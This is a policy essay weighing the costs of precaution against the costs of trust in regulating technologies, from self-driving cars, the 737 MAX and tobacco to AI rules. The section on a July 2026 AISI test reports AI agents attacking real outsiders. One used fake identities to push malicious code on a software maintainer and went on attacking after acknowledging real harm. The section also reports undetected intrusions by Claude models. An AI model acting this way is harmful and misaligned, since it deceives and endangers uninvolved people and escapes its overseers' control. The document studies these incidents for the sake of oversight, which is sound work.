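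That result is less surprising than it sounds, because if a car is already safer than the drivers it replaces, each year of waiting leads to more deaths unless early release makes later cars worse or less popular. In the model, the cars also improve with use, which makes waiting look even worse.

Early release could most plausibly increase deaths by provoking a public backlash. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a figure of 35,200 deaths on US roads in one year. At that rate, if cars that are 10% safer did half of the country's driving for ten years, they would save 1,760 lives a year, or 17,600 in total. Cars that are 90% safer, doing the same share of the driving, would then save 15,840 a year. If anger about crashes in the first decade delayed those safer cars by a little over 13 months, the delay would cancel the whole gain.

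The other difficulty is knowing when a car is 10% safer. Deaths are too rare for test driving to show this, but injury crashes are much more common, and about 65 million miles of injury data would give an even chance of proving it. A regulator that accepted injuries as a guide to deaths could therefore use RAND's rule, but only after the cars had driven many millions of miles.

The argument also applies to AI systems that replace people at a task with a known error rate, such as reading scans. It is much weaker for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, because withholding that model doesn't leave a slightly worse human performing the same useful service, and harm done in the first year might be irreversible.

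### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because the manufacturers have more engineers and know their aircraft better. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in 2017. On 29 October 2018 a MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

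In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't fully understood MCAS, partly because information about the changes had not reached the right people. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did work on the FAA's behalf. After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in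 a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the test.

The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

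People still disagree about how much to blame delegation. A committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was sound and that delegation should continue. Flying had become extremely safe during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation. In December 2020, Congress changed the law to give the FAA more control over the employees who do the delegated work, but kept delegation itself. This seems sensible, because the investigations found fault mainly with hidden information, pressure on staff and weak checking by the FAA.

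The case also counts against relying on liability alone. The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, far more than making MCAS compare both sensors from the start would have cost. Boeing had a strong financial reason to prevent the crashes but misjudged the risk, and an AI developer could make the same mistake.

Delegation in AI regulation would need rules that address these failures. Developers should have to report failed tests to the regulator, and any large increase in a system's capabilities should reopen the review. Boeing's staff had built good 737s for decades, but that record gave the FAA little evidence about the safety of a new system with more power over the tail.

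### Tobacco and energy

Tobacco companies kept evidence of harm from the public for decades. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue for compulsory disclosure. They drew on documents from the time and looked for moments when a different rule could have changed the outcome.

Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet that smoking "may be hazardous". The industry had lobbied for this wording and against stronger proposals, including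 a South Dakota bill for a skull and crossbones. Federal rules then overrode stricter state rules.

The Surgeon General's 2014 report attributed more than 20 million American deaths since 1964 to smoking. If honest disclosure had prevented just 1% of those deaths, it would have saved 200,000 lives. Nobody knows the real percentage, since many people kept smoking after they knew the danger. Doctors and newspapers had also reported some of the evidence, so the public didn't depend entirely on the tobacco companies for information.

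In the energy case, oil companies' internal simulations predicted global warming. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found in 2023 that 63% to 83% of the projections by Exxon's scientists from 1977 to 2003 were accurate. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment would have given policymakers better evidence sooner. It probably would have, but disclosure helps only if somebody is willing to act on it. Government scientists were publishing similar predictions by the 1980s, and most governments still did little.

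Bommasani and colleagues fairly caution that AI companies may not have the same motives, and they note that many have published safety frameworks. The comparison is still useful because AI developers also hold evidence that outsiders lack. A company can make dishonest public statements even when its scientists are honest and competent, so a regulator should be able to see the scientists' results directly.

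### How many alarms were false?

Famous disasters make precaution look wise, but critics point to scares that came to nothing. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked a list of such scares in a review published in 2013 in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency.

They gathered 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. A case counted as a real one only if a government had acted against a supposed danger and later evidence showed that the danger wasn't there. Only four passed:

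- the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme in the United States
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on irradiated food
- the response to a disease of maize called southern corn leaf blight

In the remaining cases, the risk turned out to be real, the science was still unsettled, governments had never regulated the supposed danger, or the critics were really objecting to a trade-off between risks.

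The 88 cases are the ones critics happened to name, not a sample of everything governments have restricted, so four out of 88, or about 5%, is not the chance that a precaution is a mistake. Critics seldom list a product that a regulator blocked before launch, because no one knows whether it would have been harmless.

The definition also keeps the count low. Showing that an alarm was false requires evidence that the product is safe, but a ban removes most of the opportunities to gather that evidence and much of the funding for it. Unsettled cases therefore stay unsettled and are never counted among the four. A restriction on a real but tiny risk isn't counted either, even if it did far more harm than it prevented. Japan's nuclear shutdown, for example, wouldn't count because nuclear accidents are a real danger.

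Hansen and Tickner show that critics exaggerated their list of false alarms. Their review is evidence against the claim that most environmental scares were baseless, but it doesn't show that a cautious regulator's next restriction will probably be right.

### A near miss with AI agents

In July 2026, AISI tested AI agents on a hacking challenge in a simulated network, running it 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). To measure the most the models could do, the institute left internet access on and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

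In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

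AISI had trusted the new models partly because of how earlier ones behaved. It had judged open internet access acceptable for the earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions hadn't clearly been necessary before. Nobody was watching the runs live. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

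The numbers are poor evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

The hardest question is whether Mythos 5 thought the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the situation in simulated copies. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

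In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in only 2% of those that began in the middle or later stages of the attack, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). Adding evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%, so an honest misunderstanding seems unlikely to fully explain the attack. However, AISI warns that nobody knows whether the model's reasoning caused the attack or merely justified a plan it was already following. Replays that start partway through also can't show how often a model would begin an attack.

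Experts disagree about whether AISI was careless. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Both are right about the monitoring, which would have let AISI learn the same thing with less risk to strangers.

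Other incidents went further and took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the four intrusions by Claude models. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. Staff found the fourth, from January, in August, after noticing that the search had left out some transcripts. They then searched about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. A regulator shouldn't treat an absence of reports as strong evidence of safety, since even the company with the best access overlooked an intrusion for seven months.

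### What AI rules have cost so far

The clearest measurements come from a four-week restriction in Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries before and after the block.

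Their first study covered more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Italian users' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More people in Italy also used tools that get around internet blocks, which let some avoid the ban. A later study by the same economists, with more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The harm was therefore short-lived and uneven. This is weak evidence of what a longer ban on today's agents would do, because they do far more of a programmer's work than ChatGPT did in 2023.

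Product delays are easier to date than to explain. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions about privacy. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU in April 2025, blaming uncertainty about the EU's competition law. These delays of four to six months concerned privacy and competition rather than the safety of advanced AI. Apple also had an interest in blaming the competition law, because it wanted that law changed.

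Privacy rules have been studied better. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined the Google Play app store before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. They found that about a third of the apps left and that the number of new apps fell by half. This is good evidence that a broad rule can drive out small, little-known products. A licensing law for a few large AI developers would presumably affect far fewer businesses.

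The best-known estimates of the total cost of the EU's AI Act are forecasts by parties to the debate. In 2021, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the European Commission's cost study, replied that the forecast misused their numbers by treating a worst case as typical. Nobody can yet check either group's figures against experience, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems haven't taken effect.

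Companies also warn that strict rules will drive AI abroad. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. Such threats are weak evidence that companies will leave, because they are easy to make and may win concessions. The Italian study at least measured what users did, and it suggests that some will reach a blocked service from inside the country.

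Governments have measured the benefits of AI rules no better than the costs. A company that cancels a dangerous release because of a disclosure law has little reason to say so. Regulators could improve the evidence on both sides by collecting data on compliance costs, launch dates and incidents before and after a rule takes effect.

### Who pays and who notices

| Case | Who bore the loss | When people could see it | What authorities or users could reverse |
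|---|---|---|---|
| Strict drug standards | Patients who never received an effective drug | Possibly never | The standard |
| Nuclear shutdown | People who cut back on heating | Years later, through statistics | The shutdown, slowly |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crew | At once | The aircraft's permission to fly, within days |
| Tobacco | Mostly smokers | After decades | The habit, but not all of the damage |
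| July 2026 test | Nobody, though strangers faced the risk | After about three days | The agents' access, within an hour |

People notice a harm when it is sudden and has an obvious cause, whether misplaced trust or misplaced precaution produced it. Critics of precaution often say instead that the public sees missed harms and overlooks false alarms. That fits the 737 MAX and the rejected drugs, but not tobacco, which killed vastly more people than the MAX while each death looked like an ordinary illness. A ban can also be just as visible if it takes away something people already use, as happened when Italians lost access to ChatGPT in 2023.

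Trust-based rules depend on people noticing harm. To detect slow harms, such as a tutoring program slightly weakening the reading skills of millions of children, a regulator needs to set up comparison groups before release or early in the product's use.

The people who bear the loss often have little say in the decision. A patient with pancreatic cancer might accept a much riskier drug than the FDA would allow, while passengers on the 737 MAX never knew they were relying on one sensor. Asking those affected helps when they can understand and refuse the risk. It doesn't help people like the software maintainer in the July test, who hadn't agreed to take part.

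The internet is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, researchers were warning about weak computer security in the 1970s, when few machines shared a network. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell University student, released a program to count connected computers. It spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but most of the weaknesses remained, and by the time businesses depended on the internet, its basic design was very hard to change.

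Restrictions can also become hard to reverse as engineers leave, small companies close, and officials grow used to a ban. Japan did not restart a reactor under its new rules until August 2015, and by then utilities had spent years buying other fuel. Even so, a government can usually undo a restriction on an AI model more easily than it can undo the release of the model's weights.

### Why past cases cannot settle an unprecedented harm

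Suppose 100 AI systems have gone on sale without a catastrophe. By the 3/*n* rule, the chance of catastrophe per system could still be as high as about 3%. If a catastrophe would cost €100 billion, the expected loss from the next system could be anything from almost nothing to €3 billion.

Now suppose that restricting a harmless system costs €10 million. Restriction is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000, and 100 releases without a catastrophe are consistent with chances far above and far below that. It would take about 30,000 such releases to show by counting alone that the chance was below 1 in 10,000. Even then, the count would be useful only if the next system resembled the earlier ones, and developers build new models to do things the old ones couldn't.

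Adding cases from other industries doesn't fix this. Someone who compares AI to tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol will expect it to be dangerous, while someone who compares it to bicycles, microwave ovens and saccharin will expect it to be safe. The answer depends on which list AI belongs to, and that is what they disagree about. Past cases are also a biased guide to the very worst harms, because nobody would be left to record a technology that had killed everyone.

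A regulator can use other evidence. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, nobody had to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. For AI, the regulator can break a feared catastrophe into steps and ask what is known about each. An agent would have to attempt something harmful, get past people and barriers, and do damage nobody could contain. The July test is good evidence that the first step can happen. It is weaker evidence about the second, since a person stopped the worst attempt, and it shows almost nothing about the third.

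Reasoning like this can also fail. In 1976 American health officials had plausible grounds to expect a deadly flu pandemic, because a soldier had died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused a nerve disorder in roughly one recipient in 100,000. The officials had good reason to prepare the vaccine, but they could have stockpiled it until they saw signs that the virus was spreading. That would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm.
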